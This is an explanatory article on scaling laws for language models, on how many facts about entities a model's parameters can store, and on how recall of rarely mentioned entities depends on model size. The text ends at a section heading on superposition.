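# Scaling laws for how language models represent entities, and what they imply for capability forecasts

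## Entities, model size and scaling laws

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a measure of a model's performance to its size, the amount of text it was trained on, or the computation used to train it. Developers use scaling laws to decide how large a model to build before paying for it. The question here is how a model's handling of entities changes with scale. An entity is a discrete thing that a text can refer to, such as a person, place or object.

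### Three abilities in one story

Marta and Jonas flew from Lisbon to Oslo. Marta carried a red suitcase and Jonas a blue one. At the airport Jonas left his suitcase in a locker, and Marta, who had a bad shoulder, handed him hers.

Naming the country they landed in takes stored knowledge, meaning facts that a model holds in its weights and recalls without a document at hand, because the story never mentions Norway. The story does give the colour of the suitcase Marta set out with, but a reader has to keep red with Marta and blue with Jonas, which researchers call binding. Working out which suitcase Jonas has in his hand at the end is entity tracking. No sentence states that it is the red one, so a reader has to infer it from two changes that the story describes.

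"Entity modelling" covers all three abilities, but each is measured differently, and a score for one cannot substitute for a score for another. For stored knowledge, researchers count correct answers to factual questions or estimate how many bits of factual information the weights hold per parameter. For binding, they increase the number of pairs in a text until recall fails. For tracking, they ask about final states after a series of changes.

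All three depend on telling entities apart, which names make difficult. "Paris" may be a city in France or one in Texas (ambiguity), while "the US" and "the United States" are the same country (variability). *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the internal representations of five models, the lists of numbers a model computes as it reads, cluster together for mentions of the same entity and stay apart for mentions of different ones. On measures where 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.66 and 0.9. This separation is good but clearly imperfect, and five models are too few to show how it changes with size.

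### Parameters, tokens and loss

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model's weights, and their count is the usual measure of size. Training text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the web text used for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a word averaged 1.4 tokens.

Language models are trained to predict the next token. At every position in the text, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the text. For example, if "Norway" follows "Oslo is the capital of", a model that gives "Norway" a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30 nats (natural-logarithm units) at that position. The loss is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5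 and 0.01 at 0.99. Even an ideal model would have an average loss above zero, because real text is not perfectly predictable.

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger model must be trained on less text.

### The Kaplan and Hoffmann formulas

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, when data was plentiful, loss followed

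L(N) = (N_c / N)^α_N

where L is the loss and N the number of parameters, leaving out the embedding tables that convert tokens and their positions into numbers. The exponent α_N was 0.076. The constant N_c, about 8.8 × 10^13, only sets the scale and depends on how the text is cut into tokens. A matching formula covers large models that are short of data: L(D) = (D_c / D)^α_D, where D is the number of training tokens, α_D is 0.095 and D_c is about 5.4 × 10^13. One expression joins the two:

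L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D

The practical advice that came out of this work was to spend most of any extra computation on a bigger model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, disagreed. They trained over 400 models, the largest above 16 billion parameters, and fitted a different form:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (Hoffmann et al., 2022) models loss as L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still incur, estimated at 1.69. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34. The third is the penalty for training on only D tokens, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. The paper concludes that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, Hoffmann et al. trained Chinchilla,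 a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of computation as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the Kaplan result, then removed three causes of its disagreement with the Hoffmann result one at a time. Kaplan's team had left the model's last layer out of the computation count, used a warm-up phase of training that was too long for small models, and not tuned the optimiser settings to each model size. Correcting all three produced the Hoffmann result. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also attributes much of the disagreement to what was counted, because Kaplan's team excluded embedding parameters, which make up a large share of a small model.

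The Hoffmann coefficients also needed correction. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 data points from a published figure and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The corrected equation is L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366. The standard error on 2085 is almost 1,300, so its third digit is not reliable. The original coefficients implied that about 70 training tokens per parameter was the best use of computation, although Hoffmann's team had trained Chinchilla with about 20. The corrected coefficients imply about 20, which resolves the inconsistency. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that this ratio holds even when the models' parameter counts change by as much as 15 percent.

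Developers now often go far beyond that ratio because smaller models are cheaper to run. The Hoffmann formula is least accurate for this kind of lopsided training. It adds the two penalties as if they were independent, but *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) showed that they interact: growing size and data together lowers the loss by more than the sum predicts. The paper therefore raises the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power k, where k = 1 gives the Hoffmann law. The Hoffmann formula is also meant for models that see each token once, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out, and many models now train on the same text several times.

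### What an exponent does

When a quantity falls with model size as a power law, making the model ten times larger multiplies the quantity by 10 to the power of minus the exponent, whatever the starting size. That is a fall of 16 percent at an exponent of 0.076 and 54 percent at 0.34. Halving the quantity takes a model about 9,100 times larger at an exponent of 0.076, but only about 8 times larger at 0.34.

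Hoffmann's exponent and Kaplan's apply to different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean that Hoffmann's team found size to be far more valuable. Comparing the numbers for models of one and ten billion parameters with unlimited data shows this.

| | 1 billion parameters | 10 billion parameters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan: total loss (exponent 0.076) | 2.38 | 1.99 | −16% |
| Hoffmann: size penalty alone (exponent 0.34) | 0.35 | 0.16 | −54% |
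| Hoffmann: total loss, with E = 1.69 | 2.04 | 1.85 | −9% |

The larger exponent goes with the smaller fall in total loss because it applies only to the loss above the constant E. Most of the total loss is E, which no increase in size removes. The rows use different datasets and tokens, so they don't show which formula is better. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), fits that omit E produce exponents that are much too low.

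### Logistic curves and measures of fit

Power laws suit loss, which can keep creeping down towards a floor. They suit test accuracy less well, since accuracy starts at chance and cannot pass 100 percent. For such scores researchers often fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

accuracy = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here c is the chance level, x the logarithm of model size, m the midpoint of the rise and k its steepness. Suppose a four-choice test has c at 25 percent, a midpoint at 10 billion parameters and k = 3 for each tenfold increase in model size. The curve gives 25 percent at 100 million parameters, 29 percent at one billion, 63 percent at ten billion and 96 percent at a hundred billion. Someone who had tested only the two smallest models would have very little evidence for predicting the scores of the larger ones.

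R-squared, the most common summary of how well a curve fits, is the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for. A value of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. High values are easy to get over a wide range of sizes and are weak evidence about anything outside that range. In one set of training runs by Videau and colleagues, the Hoffmann formula reached an R-squared of 0.992 and missed held-out losses within the range by 0.8 percent on average. For the largest runs, well outside the range, it missed by 5.2 percent, which is a large error given that a tenfold increase in size changed the loss by only 9 percent in the table above. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, found much the same with Hoffmann's own data. The formula described the full set well, but its predictions got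 worse when they fitted it to the runs that used less computation and tested it on runs with up to 50 times more.

A forecast should include a prediction interval. A 90 percent prediction interval is the range that should contain the result of one new model nine times out of ten. It is wider than a confidence band, which covers uncertainty about the average curve but not the scatter of individual models around it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) illustrates how even a confidence band widens as a forecast moves away from the data. Both kinds of interval assume that the curve has the right shape, and if it does not, the true uncertainty is larger than either one shows.

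### Total and active parameters

So far "size" has meant a single number, but many recent models have both a total parameter count and a smaller count of parameters active for each token. In these mixture-of-experts models, some layers consist of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. For example, a model might have 64 experts of 1.5 billion parameters each, plus 4 billion parameters that every token passes through, for a total of 100 billion. If the router selects four experts per token, each token uses only 10 billion parameters.

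Total parameters determine how much memory a model takes up, and active parameters determine most of the computation per token. Zhao and Ren define N as the active count, which makes sense for a law about training compute. The choice is less clearly right for stored knowledge, because a fact can be stored in an expert that most tokens don't use. In a dense model every token uses every parameter, so the two counts are the same, and a curve fitted to dense models can't be used to decide which count to enter for a mixture-of-experts model.

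### Zipf's law and the long tail

The amount of training text also doesn't show how unevenly the text covers the world. Zipf's law, first known from word counts, holds that the item ranked r-th by frequency occurs about 1/r times as often as the most frequent one. Mentions of entities are similarly skewed, and most entities are in the long tail of rarely mentioned ones. If the most-mentioned person in a body of text appears a million times, then under Zipf's law the thousandth would appear about a thousand times and the hundred-thousandth about ten times.

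The skew may also help explain why loss follows power laws. In Zhao and Ren's simple model, training draws features of the world at random, common ones more often, and seeing a feature once is enough to learn it. Training soon covers the common features. After that, each increase in data reaches somewhat rarer and less important features, and the remaining error falls as a power law. Its exponent is (b − 1) / z, where b measures how fast importance declines with rank and z measures how fast frequency does. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) also assumes Zipf-distributed tokens, but obtains curves of the classical form from limited model size rather than limited data.

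Zipf's law probably doesn't fully explain scaling laws. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted the data exponent from two other properties of text: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how much each extra token of context helps prediction. The predicted exponents were about 0.19 for a set of children's stories and 0.14 for Wikipedia articles, close to what they measured in trained models. They also cite experiments in which power laws appeared even though the training data had no Zipfian skew.

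### Average loss and particular abilities

Every formula above predicts the average loss over all tokens, and very few tokens depend on any one entity. Suppose the name of the river in an obscure village appears once in a million tokens, and a larger model raises its probability from 0.001 to 0.9. The larger model recalls the name reliably, but its average loss is only about 0.000007 nats lower. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that loss differs by roughly 0.02 nats between training runs that vary only in their random starting point, which is about three thousand times as much.

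Kaplan and colleagues (2020) warned that a smooth decline in loss may hide qualitative changes in capability, a possibility later discussed as emergence. Benchmark scores partly support this concern. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) fitted a Kaplan-style law to each of a dozen benchmarks across 92 open models. Some tasks followed the law far better than others, and scores on a test of truthfulness seemed to get worse with scale before they got better. Adding information about architecture and training data improved the predictions by a relative 3 to 28 percent over size and token count alone. Two models with the same number of parameters and training tokens can therefore differ in what they are able to do, so forecasters have to measure directly how many entities a larger model can track.

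## How many facts about entities the weights can hold

To find out how much a model can store, researchers usually train models of several sizes from scratch on invented facts and measure how much each one can reproduce. Because the facts are invented, the researchers know exactly how much information they contain and can be sure that the models did not learn them from other data. Most of these studies find that storage grows in direct proportion to the number of parameters, although their estimates of the constant range from under 1 bit per parameter to nearly 4. In October 2026, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues challenged this proportional law in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, which found that a model's width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

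### Invented biographies and the 2-bit estimate

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of fictional people. A program draws each person's attributes at random from fixed lists and uses templates to write them up in six sentences. A choice among n equally likely options carries log2(n) bits, so the lengths of the lists determine the number of bits per person.

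| Attribute | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Field of study | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

One sentence gives the city where the person works, which adds no information because the employer determines the city. Names add about 7 bits per person in a set of a million people, because the program picks them from 160 million possibilities.

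The next step is to estimate how many of these bits a trained model has learned. Since average loss reveals little about particular facts, Allen-Zhu and Li add up the loss on only the tokens that state them. A model that knows nothing about a person can do no better than give each of the 200 cities a probability of 1/200, for a loss of 7.64 bits. If training raises the probability of the right city to 0.5, the loss falls to 1 bit, and the model has learned 6.64 bits. For all N people together, the result is

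bits per parameter = N × [(log2 N_0 − name loss) + (log2 S_0 − attribute loss)] / P

where N_0 is the number of possible names, S_0 the number of possible combinations of attributes, P the number of parameters, and both losses are in bits per person. Partial knowledge earns partial credit, for example when a model has the right year of birth but the wrong day. *Physics of Language Models* (2025), a later paper in the same series, uses this measure to compare model designs.

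Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, apart from some small terms, the weights must hold at least this much information to produce such losses. The proof requires the facts to be drawn at random, because someone who knew them in advance could build them into the program, and the model would then need no parameters.

The models were based on OpenAI's GPT-2, had 1 million to 500 million parameters, and were trained on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people. Each fact occurred 1,000 times during training. The fullest models stored just over 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. When the facts amounted to 1.8 bits per parameter or less, the models learned nearly all of them. It made little difference whether a model was deep and narrow or shallow and wide.

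At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters holds 2 billion bits. At 47.6 bits per person, that is enough for about 42 million people, not counting their names.

Stored bits are only useful if a model can answer questions with them, so Allen-Zhu and Li trained each model further on questions and answers about half of the people, then asked it about the other half. Accuracy remained good except in models at the limit of their capacity, where it was 1.2 times lower. This result depends on varied wording in the biographies. When each person had one fixed biography, models still stored nearly 2 bits per parameter, but the same researchers had earlier found that such models could answer hardly any questions.

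*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) also found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter, in models of 1 million to 40 million parameters and again at 1,000 exposures. Some of those models ran the text through the same layers four times, which made them better at combining facts but did not let them store more. The limit therefore seems to depend on the number of parameters and very little on computation per token.

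Allen-Zhu and Li extend their figure of 2 bits per parameter to a model with 7 billion parameters, 14 times larger than any they trained. Such a model would hold 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. This comparison is much less secure than the measurement, because nobody has counted the bits in those texts. It relies on an estimate that the texts contain 20.5 billion words and a judgement that each word carries less than 0.7 bits of knowledge.

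### Exposures and other influences on capacity

With 100 exposures to each fact instead of 1,000, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. At that rate, the billion-parameter model in the example would hold facts about 21 million people. A fact can have many more exposures than there are passes through the training data, because one pass may include thousands of differently worded statements of a well-known fact.

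Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, traced how capacity rises with training. They used real facts from a register of companies and repeated the same text on every pass. Capacity followed

C = C* − a × e^(−b × passes)

where C* is the capacity after unlimited training, and a and b are fitted constants. With fewer than about 35 passes, the models could memorise almost nothing to the required standard. The curve flattened out at around 1,000 passes. As a check, Lu and colleagues gave a model 10 percent more facts than its fitted C*, and it still failed to learn them all after 3,000 passes.

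Other text in the training data can matter even more than the number of exposures. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with "junk" biographies of people who appeared too rarely for the model to learn about them. The junk made up seven eighths of the tokens. At 100 exposures, it cut the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20, so the billion-parameter model would hold about 1 million people instead of 21 million. Even at 1,000 exposures, capacity was 1.3 times lower than at 100 exposures without junk. Junk that repeated the same few facts did no harm. Putting a special marker at the start of each useful text reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, apparently because the model learned which texts were worth memorising.

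A model's design affects its capacity mostly when exposures are few. Allen-Zhu and Li found that removing all the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, did not reduce capacity per parameter at 1,000 exposures but reduced it by a factor of more than 1.5 at 100. The newer LLaMA and Mistral designs matched GPT-2 at 1,000 exposures in all but the smallest models, but their capacity was lower by a factor of 1.3 at 100.

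Their experiments also show that a mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count is a fairly good guide to how much knowledge it can store. They tested models with 32 experts per layer, in which each token used under 9 percent of the parameters. Per total parameter, dense models stored 1.3 times as much as these models at 1,000 exposures and 1.5 times as much at 100. Counting only the active parameters would be very misleading, because it would put capacity at about 17 bits per parameter.

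Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 barely reduced capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. They rounded the weights only after training, and they suggest that 4-bit models might do better if training took the rounding into account.

### Studies that count other things

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2020) gives an early measurement of how many statements a model can store from Wikidata, a public database of facts about entities. At 80 percent accuracy, a model with 55 million parameters could store 1 million facts and one with 160 million could store 7 million. Heinzerling and Inui describe the growth as linear, but it is not proportional, since about three times the parameters gave seven times the facts. The count also depends heavily on the accuracy required. A model with 125 million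 parameters could store 1 million facts at 95 percent accuracy or 5 million at 79 percent.

Lu and colleagues also counted whole facts. They defined a model's capacity as the size of the largest set of facts from which it could reproduce 95 percent exactly. Capacity grew linearly with non-embedding parameters, and a line fitted to models with at most 38 million of these parameters also predicted well the capacity of a model with 308 million.

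They then estimated that memorising all of Wikidata, which has about 15 billion facts, would take a model with about 1,000 billion non-embedding parameters and 100 passes through the data. That model would be more than 3,000 times the size of the largest one in their company experiments, so the estimate extrapolates the line much further than the eightfold test did.

The estimate also looks high compared with the 2-bit law. At 100 exposures, 67 parameters per fact should hold about 67 bits, but picking one entity out of 100 million takes only 27. If every fact in Wikidata needed 27 bits, a model that stored 2 bits per parameter could hold all 15 billion facts in about 200 billion parameters. Part of the gap probably arises because Lu and colleagues give no credit for nearly right answers. Their figure is best read as the number of parameters needed to memorise Wikidata with one particular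 training method, and a better method might need a much smaller model.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter by training models on random tokens, which contain no facts. Each training sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carried 11 bits and a sequence 704. They calculated how many bits a trained model would save when used to compress its training data. The saving grew as they added sequences and then levelled off, and they took the plateau as the model's capacity.

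Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter when each parameter took up 16 bits of memory and 3.83 when it took up 32. Doubling the memory for each parameter raised capacity by only 9 percent. Individual 16-bit models stored between 2.9 and 3.9 bits per parameter.

This estimate may be higher than 2 bits because random sequences have no grammar or vocabulary to learn, which leaves the whole model free for storage, and because training was much longer. About 36,000 sequences filled a model with 6.9 million parameters, and with that many sequences, each one appeared more than 50,000 times in training. The 3.6-bit figure is probably closer to a ceiling on raw storage, and the 2-bit figure is probably a better guide to how many facts a model can hold.

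Neither constant is universal. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the procedure of Morris and colleagues but used random labels, and found only 0.78 bits per parameter, or 0.83 when the fitted line was forced through zero. Storage still grew roughly linearly with model size, so the linear relationship has much stronger support than any particular constant. This matters for work such as *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter to relate the factual recall of closed models to their size.

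| Study | What it counts | Parameters included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinzerling and Inui | Facts, at 80% accuracy | All trainable | 1 fact per 23 to 55 parameters |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Bits of facts about people | All but unused embedding rows | 2 bits at 1,000 exposures, 1 bit at 100 |
| Lu and colleagues | Facts, at 95% accuracy | Non-embedding only | 1 fact per 67 parameters at 100 passes (Wikidata) |
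| Morris and colleagues | Bits of random sequences | All | About 3.6 bits |

### The logarithmic challenge

Which parameters to include is central to the dispute over the linear law. Basareh and colleagues used facts made of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Paris, capital of, France". They gave each set of facts three relations and drew every object at random from the list of entities. The models were single-layer transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers whose length is the model's width.

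For each set of facts, they looked for the smallest width at which a model could answer every question correctly. They tuned the training much more thoroughly than earlier studies had, and allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact. The width needed was 3.3 on average for 45 facts, 10.3 for 1,560 and 19 for 49,920. The best fit was

width = 2.756 × ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

where N is the number of facts. Under this formula, ten times as many facts require only about 6 more units of width once N is large. A statistical test accepted this curve and rejected a power law with an exponent of 0.259. The rejection depends on the largest sets, because with data only up to 6,240 facts the test accepted both.

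Non-embedding parameters grow with the square of the width, so they would grow just with the square of the logarithm of N. The contradiction with the linear law is only apparent, because most of the information must be stored elsewhere. The largest model has 4,617 non-embedding parameters, and its 49,920 facts contain about 700,000 bits. Storing all of those bits in these parameters would take 152 bits per parameter, but computers normally use 16 or 32.

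Every entity in this experiment is a single token with its own row in the embedding table, so each new entity adds parameters. The table's share of the parameters grows from 25 percent at 45 facts to 99 percent at 49,920. When Basareh and colleagues count every parameter, capacity rises at first and then levels off at between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest sets of facts. This is close to the figure that Allen-Zhu and Li found with biographies.

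The logarithm comes from the number of bits needed to identify an entity. The largest set has 16,640 entities, each the subject of three facts. Picking one object out of 16,640 takes 14 bits, so each row of the table has to hold about 42 bits. At 2.2 bits per number, this takes 19 numbers, which is the width Basareh and colleagues measured. Doubling the number of entities doubles the number of rows but adds one bit to each fact, so each row gets only slightly longer.

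Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) explain how such a model can work in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. The row for a subject is a sum of vectors, one for each fact, and the rest of the network selects the part of the sum that answers the question. They prove that a width proportional to R × log N is enough for N subjects with R relations each, and note that the total number of parameters is similar to earlier constructions.

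Two of their experiments support this account. In the first, they froze a trained network, invented new facts and calculated new rows for the embedding table. The network answered many questions about the new facts without any further training, so it could not have been storing the old ones itself. In the second, they filled the subjects' rows with random numbers and kept them fixed during training. The width needed then grew as a power of N, with an exponent of about 1 when the feed-forward layer had a fixed size and about 1/2 when it grew with the model. In both cases, the number of feed-forward weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of facts.

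Basareh and colleagues ran a similar check with the number of facts fixed at 9,216. They used fewer and fewer entities, with more relations for each, which shrank the table's vocabulary by a factor of 48. They measured the widths below, and the last two columns follow from their formula for the number of parameters.

| Entities | Relations | Width needed | Share of parameters outside the table | Bits per parameter, all included |
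|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,216 | 1 | 6.0 | 1% | 2.2 |
| 3,072 | 3 | 15.3 | 6% | 2.1 |
| 576 | 16 | 38.0 | 44% | 2.1 |
| 144 | 64 | 46.3 | 73% | 1.8 |
| 96 | 96 | 45.0 | 74% | 1.8 |

As the table shrinks, the rest of the model grows to replace it, and total storage stays close to 2 bits per parameter. The results on depth fit the same pattern. At a width of 8, going from 1 layer to 16 raised capacity from 730 facts to 4,850, which is less than sevenfold. The number of bits stored rose about ninefold, because each fact now specified one entity from a longer list. The total number of parameters, including the larger table, also rose about ninefold.

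These results do not support Basareh and colleagues' suggestion that language models may hold substantially more knowledge than earlier estimates indicate. Their point about tuning is stronger, because when they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as they say earlier studies did, the number of non-embedding parameters had to grow faster than the number of facts.

Poor tuning may also have hidden savings in capacity when facts follow from one another. Lu and colleagues found that a model had to store the forward and reverse versions of a fact as if they were unrelated. Basareh and colleagues also found no savings on redundant facts with limited tuning, but with full tuning, models needed less width for symmetric relations, such as "sibling of", and for facts that combine two others.

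### The limit on total storage

A counting argument shows why no model design can keep storage growing faster than linearly with the number of parameters. A model with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(P × b) possible settings. A set of facts containing B bits has 2^B possible versions, and a model needs a different setting to recall each version perfectly, so B cannot exceed P × b. At fixed precision, this limit grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

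This matters for ordinary language models because their vocabulary is fixed. They spell most names with several tokens, so a new person or place does not add a row to the embedding table. Basareh and colleagues did not test whether width still grows logarithmically with a fixed vocabulary. Logarithmic growth could not continue indefinitely, because the number of facts would soon exceed what the parameters can hold.

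One theoretical result needs fewer parameters than the linear law implies, but only by storing more bits in each parameter. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, proved that a transformer can memorise the labels of N sequences with a number of parameters proportional to √N, apart from logarithmic factors, and that it cannot do so with fewer. Their construction is very narrow and very deep, and each parameter needs about √N bits of precision. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a million yes-or-no labels would take 1,000 parameters of 1,000 bits each, or a million bits in total. As Kajitsuka and Sato point out, this saves no storage. The reduction in parameter count is not available with 16-bit parameters.

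Theoretical limits also depend on what the model has to reproduce. According to *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024), a one-layer transformer needs parameters in proportion to the number of contexts multiplied by the vocabulary size. This is far more than the square-root bound requires, because the model has to match the whole next-token distribution for each context, while recalling a fact only requires the right answer to be the most probable.

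### Predictions for a model ten times larger

The results give very different predictions if "ten times larger" is left vague. The table compares them under their own definitions of size.

| Result | What grows tenfold | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | All parameters, 1 billion to 10 billion | 42 million to 420 million people at 1,000 exposures, or 21 million to 210 million at 100 |
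| Lu and colleagues | Non-embedding parameters, 100 billion to 1,000 billion | 1.5 billion to 15 billion Wikidata facts at 100 passes |
| Morris and colleagues | All parameters, 1 billion to 10 billion | 3.6 billion to 36 billion bits of random data |
| Basareh and colleagues | Non-embedding parameters, 4,617 to about 46,000 | 49,920 to more than 100 billion facts |
| Basareh and colleagues | All parameters, 321,000 to 3.2 million | 49,920 to about 410,000 facts |
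| Kajitsuka and Sato | Number of parameters and bits in each | About 100 times as many labels |

The prediction of more than 100 billion facts extrapolates the logarithmic formula far beyond the data. It also requires an embedding table with trillions of numbers, which would make the model millions of times larger. For the same experiment, if all parameters grow tenfold and storage stays at 2.2 bits per parameter, the predicted number of facts grows about eightfold. It doesn't grow the full tenfold because the list of possible objects is longer, so identifying each fact's object takes more bits.

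The best-supported prediction is therefore that ordinary models with fixed precision will store about ten times as many bits of facts. This assumes that the training data contains ten times as many facts and repeats each one as often as before. Natural text probably doesn't meet the second condition, because many of the additional facts would be about entities it rarely mentions.

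## How recall depends on model size and on how often an entity is mentioned

Most entities in ordinary training text appear only rarely, unlike those in experiments with invented facts. Recall then depends on both model size and the number of exposures, and several groups have tried to work out how the two combine.

### Counting relevant documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, were among the first to count exposures in real training data. They took questions from two collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and searched 2.1 terabytes of text for the training documents relevant to each question. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a relevant document is one that mentions both Dante and Florence. They found these documents with an entity linker, a program that identifies which person, place or thing a name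 refers to.

The counts of relevant documents are rough. The researchers read one document counted as relevant for each of 300 questions, and found that 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question and another 27 percent contained something useful. Even so, the largest model in BLOOM, a family of open models with 560 million to 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25 percent of TriviaQA questions with about 10 relevant documents and more than 55 percent of those with about 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, it was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model.

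People who were given the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest related documents, which is evidence against the explanation that questions about rare facts are simply harder.

Kandpal and colleagues tested causation more directly by retraining a model. They first trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large web corpus. They then picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to them, and trained a second model on the remaining text. The deletions removed about 30 percent of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions that had lost many documents. On questions that had lost only a few, the two models scored about the same, because the first model had already got most of them wrong. The experiment is good evidence that exposure causes recall of common facts, but it provides little evidence about rare ones. The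 second model also trained for 30 percent fewer steps, which may account for some of the drop.

### The forecast of 10^18 parameters

Kandpal and colleagues then estimated how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rare facts. They took the Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents and fitted a straight line to BLOOM's accuracy against the logarithm of model size, with an R-squared of 0.98. Extending the line to the accuracy of people, or of a specialised question-answering system, they concluded that BLOOM would need more than 10^18 parameters. This estimate is very uncertain even by their own figures, because they give 10^15 in their introduction and got different answers from fits to other models and question sets.

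The largest BLOOM model is about 300 times the size of the smallest, and the forecast extends the line to a model nearly 6 million times larger still. It assumes that every tenfold increase in size adds the same number of percentage points to accuracy. If the true curve is logistic, a line fitted to its lower part greatly overestimates the model size needed to reach the target. The forecast also assumes that BLOOM's training recipe stays the same. Kandpal's team considered larger datasets, but expected moderate increases, such as fivefold, to help only a little. The human target was also demanding, because the people could read the relevant text while BLOOM had to answer from memory.

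Later tests suggest that the forecast was far too pessimistic, though they cannot check it exactly because they use different questions and most of the models have secret training data. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models without search tools on 1,094 questions about facts from web pages that standard quality filters throw away. Sources disagree on these facts, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910, so each question has at least two accepted answers. The three models with the most complete answers gave no accepted answer, or included a wrong one, on only 2 to 3 percent of questions. One of the three, Kimi K3, has more than a trillion parameters, up to a million times fewer than the forecast required.

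Results for the Qwen3.5 family show how much of this comes with size.

| Parameters in Qwen3.5 model | At least one accepted answer and no wrong ones | Every accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 18.7% | 1.7% |
| 9 billion | 58.5% | 12.3% |
| 27 billion | 75.0% | 19.5% |
| 122 billion | 85.5% | 28.2% |
| 397 billion | 91.5% | 32.3% |

These questions are probably easier than the rare ones from Natural Questions. Either birth date earns credit in the middle column, most of the models could reason before answering, and Pan and colleagues kept only facts they could confirm in authoritative sources such as Wikipedia. At least one question is also about someone famous, Mother Teresa. Exposure still mattered a great deal for the second answer. Models gave both answers more often when more documents in the web corpus supported the less common one. On 19 percent of the questions, no model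 gave both.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give another reason why the forecast was too pessimistic, which is that a fact may still be stored in a model's weights when the model answers wrongly. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the passage leading up to the fact and having it supply the missing name or date. They tested recall by asking four questions without the passage, two of them in reverse ("Who was born in Florence?" instead of "Where was Dante born?"), and required a correct answer to all four.

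By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent even for the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages, compared with 99.5 percent for the most-visited fifth. The gap in recall was much wider. When it answered immediately, the model could recall 63 percent of the stored facts from the least-visited pages and 85 percent of those from the most-visited. Reasoning before answering raised recall by 20 points for the least-visited pages and 11 points for the most-visited. BLOOM had to answer immediately, so its scores probably understated how much it had stored.

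Size mainly affected how many facts a model stored. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored and could not work out fell from 85 percent at 1 billion parameters to 23 percent at 27 billion. All these scores are for models working from memory. With search tools, frontier models are almost perfect on tests such as *SimpleQA Verified* (2025).

### Superposition and interference

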